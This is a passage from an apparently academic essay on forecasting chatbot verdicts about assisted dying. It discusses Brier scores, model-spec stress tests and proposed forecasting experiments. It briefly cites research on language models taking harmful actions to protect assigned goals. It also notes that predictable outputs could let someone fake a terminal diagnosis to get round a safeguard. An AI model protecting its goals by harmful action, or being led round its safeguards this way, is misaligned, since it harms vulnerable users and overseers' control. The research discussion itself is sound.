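On the right-hand side, (f − p)² is the forecaster's error, which is zero when the forecast equals p. The other term, p(1 − p), depends only on the system. If a model outputs "permit" in 70% of runs, the best possible expected score for a forecast of a single run is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who rounds 70% up to 100% has an expected score of 0.30.

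| How often the system gives its usual answer | Best possible expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 |

This limit is above zero for the hard legal questions on which models contradicted themselves over 20 identical runs. It applies only to single answers. Over 100 runs, the share of "permitted" answers from the same model will usually fall within nine percentage points of 70%. An operator could also ask the model 21 times and pass on the majority answer, which would be "permitted" about 97% of the time. This would lower the limit to about 0.03 and make the answer easier to forecast, but it would not improve the reasoning.

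Sometimes a verdict is hard to forecast only because the forecaster lacks information. If a model always answers "permitted" to one wording of a question and "forbidden" to another, anyone who sees the wording can forecast the answer perfectly. A forecaster who knows only the topic, and that users choose each wording half the time, cannot expect a Brier score better than 0.25.

A forecaster can get a low score without skill. If a model declines to give a verdict 95% of the time, anyone who always forecasts a 95% chance of that will score about 0.05. Forecasters should therefore have to beat someone who knows only how often each answer occurs. GPT-5.4 does not beat that baseline on the freedom of expression cases. Its best score is 0.182 if its yes-or-no predictions are treated as forecasts of 100% or 0%, while forecasting a 77% chance of a violation every time would have scored 0.176.

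### Forecasting from a developer's written principles

A family might try to forecast a chatbot's answer by reading its developer's published principles. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such documents settle conflicts between values. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which serving one value meant giving up some of the other. In one, an employee wanted a paragraph with no caveats telling the board that moving to cloud computing would definitely halve IT costs. The researchers also added versions that favoured one of the two values, which brought the total to more than 410,000 requests, and selected 300,000 that differed enough from one another.

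Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and Claude 4 Opus rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

Models from different companies can be expected to disagree, but five of the twelve models were from OpenAI and shared one *Model Spec*. Three models judged by majority vote whether the five models' answers complied with it. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five. All five answers complied on 76.1% of a random sample of requests, and on 17.9% of requests where the five disagreed strongly with one another.

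Sometimes the principles conflicted. When a researcher asks a risky question, a rule to assume that users mean well favours answering, while safety rules favour refusing. In other cases the *Model Spec* allowed very different answers. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe, and the judges accepted all the answers.

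The judges also interpreted the text differently. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers. Agreement among all three, adjusted for chance, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect. One judge accepted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because of what it left out. The judges had both the principles and the finished answer, so a family with only the principles would find it even harder to predict which answer they would get.

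Zhang and colleagues looked for hard cases, so ordinary requests should be easier to forecast. They did not ask anyone to make forecasts, and the models they studied are now old. For assisted dying, the principles may be a better guide to the moral question than to the letter, since OpenAI instructs the model in its 2025 text not to take a stance on legalising euthanasia.

### Stated values, earlier answers and earlier models

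Another option is to ask the model what it values. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, showed four models requests for advice and asked whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security and self-direction. The models then wrote the advice, and a separate model labelled the values in it. Agreement between the models' answers and the labels was 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect and random labels score about 0.30. Agreement fell for three of the four models when they reasoned in writing first.

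A model's stated values are therefore a weak guide to its advice, though perhaps not quite as weak as these figures suggest. The researchers counted advice as neutral on any value it did not mention, but a model can give weight to security, for example, without mentioning it. On a measure that penalises complete reversals more than small differences, GPT-4o's advice differed from its stated values by only 17% of the maximum possible.

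Researchers who can inspect the numbers a model computes while processing text have another source of evidence. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) describes a way to estimate from those numbers how strongly a model favours each value, and then predict which of two values will prevail. The method partly worked on new pairs of values in five models, and worked better when helpfulness or autonomy was involved. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot inspect these numbers.

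A model's earlier answers probably predict its next verdict best when both questions have the same format. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from related research that models have structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them. A model that ranks autonomy first in a multiple-choice test may still refuse when a user asks it to write to a clinic.

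An older version of a model can also be a poor guide to how a newer one will answer. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 20,000 requests on which five Claude models, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4 Opus, disagreed strongly. Some differences came from separate filters. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused to suggest a study plan for synthetic biology because Anthropic had added a filter for biological risks. If a developer added a similar filter for self-harm, a chatbot that used to write letters to clinics could suddenly start refusing, and users couldn't predict the change from its past answers.

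### Whether a forecastable system is a better one

A chatbot that refuses every question about assisted dying is perfectly forecastable but no use to a family that needs an answer. A system that follows the law can be useful but hard for some users to forecast, because its answers change when the law does. If a patient in Lyon asks whether a doctor can help him die, the right answer before August 2026 was no. Since then, the right answer has been that the law provides for it but doctors must wait for the decrees. After the decrees, the answer may be yes. A French lawyer could forecast all three answers, but a patient who had not followed the news might think the system was unreliable.

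Distributional pluralism also limits, by design, how well individual verdicts can be forecast. If a system answers "permitted" 60% of the time to match public opinion, nobody can expect a Brier score better than 0.24 on a single answer, although the long-run percentages are easy to forecast.

Predictable verdicts help people who need to plan. The father may lose his speech, so he needs to know now what help he can get later. But predictability can also make safeguards easier to evade. If people knew that mentioning a terminal diagnosis always produced the letter, someone in a suicidal crisis could invent a diagnosis.

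Medvedeva and McBride point out that lawyers rarely tell clients outright that they will win or lose, because the law may change and new facts may emerge. They do not consider this caution a failure, since the law has to be able to adapt. Similarly, if a chatbot asks the father questions and takes his answers into account, its verdict will be harder to forecast from his first message.

### A forecasting test for assisted dying

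Researchers could write roughly 200 messages like the family's, varying the country, the illness and the kind of help requested. For each message, forecasters would estimate the probability that a system will offer a moral verdict, that it will call the act permitted, and that it will write the letter. One group would see only how often the system had given each kind of answer in the past. Other groups would also see the developer's principles, the system's answers to other messages, or the previous version's answers to these 200. Each group should include lawyers from the countries concerned and people without legal training.

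Everyone would submit their forecasts before the system received any of the messages, which rules out hindsight. There is a precedent in court prediction. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that publishes predictions for pending cases at the European Court of Human Rights and compares them with the eventual decisions.

The researchers would then send each message 50 times, in separate conversations, to estimate how much of the score is due to chance. Suppose the system writes a particular letter in 90% of runs and a group had forecast 60%. The group's expected score is 0.18, of which 0.09 comes from variation in the system's answers and 0.09 from the error in the group's forecast.

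The French decrees expected in 2027 offer a chance to test whether forecasters can predict how the answers to messages from Lyon will change with the law. If the system follows local law, those answers should change while the answers to messages from London stay the same, and French lawyers should forecast the change better than other people. If forecasters who had read the developer's principles did no better than those who knew only the past frequencies, the developer could help families more by publishing sample answers, including examples of letters the system will and will not write.
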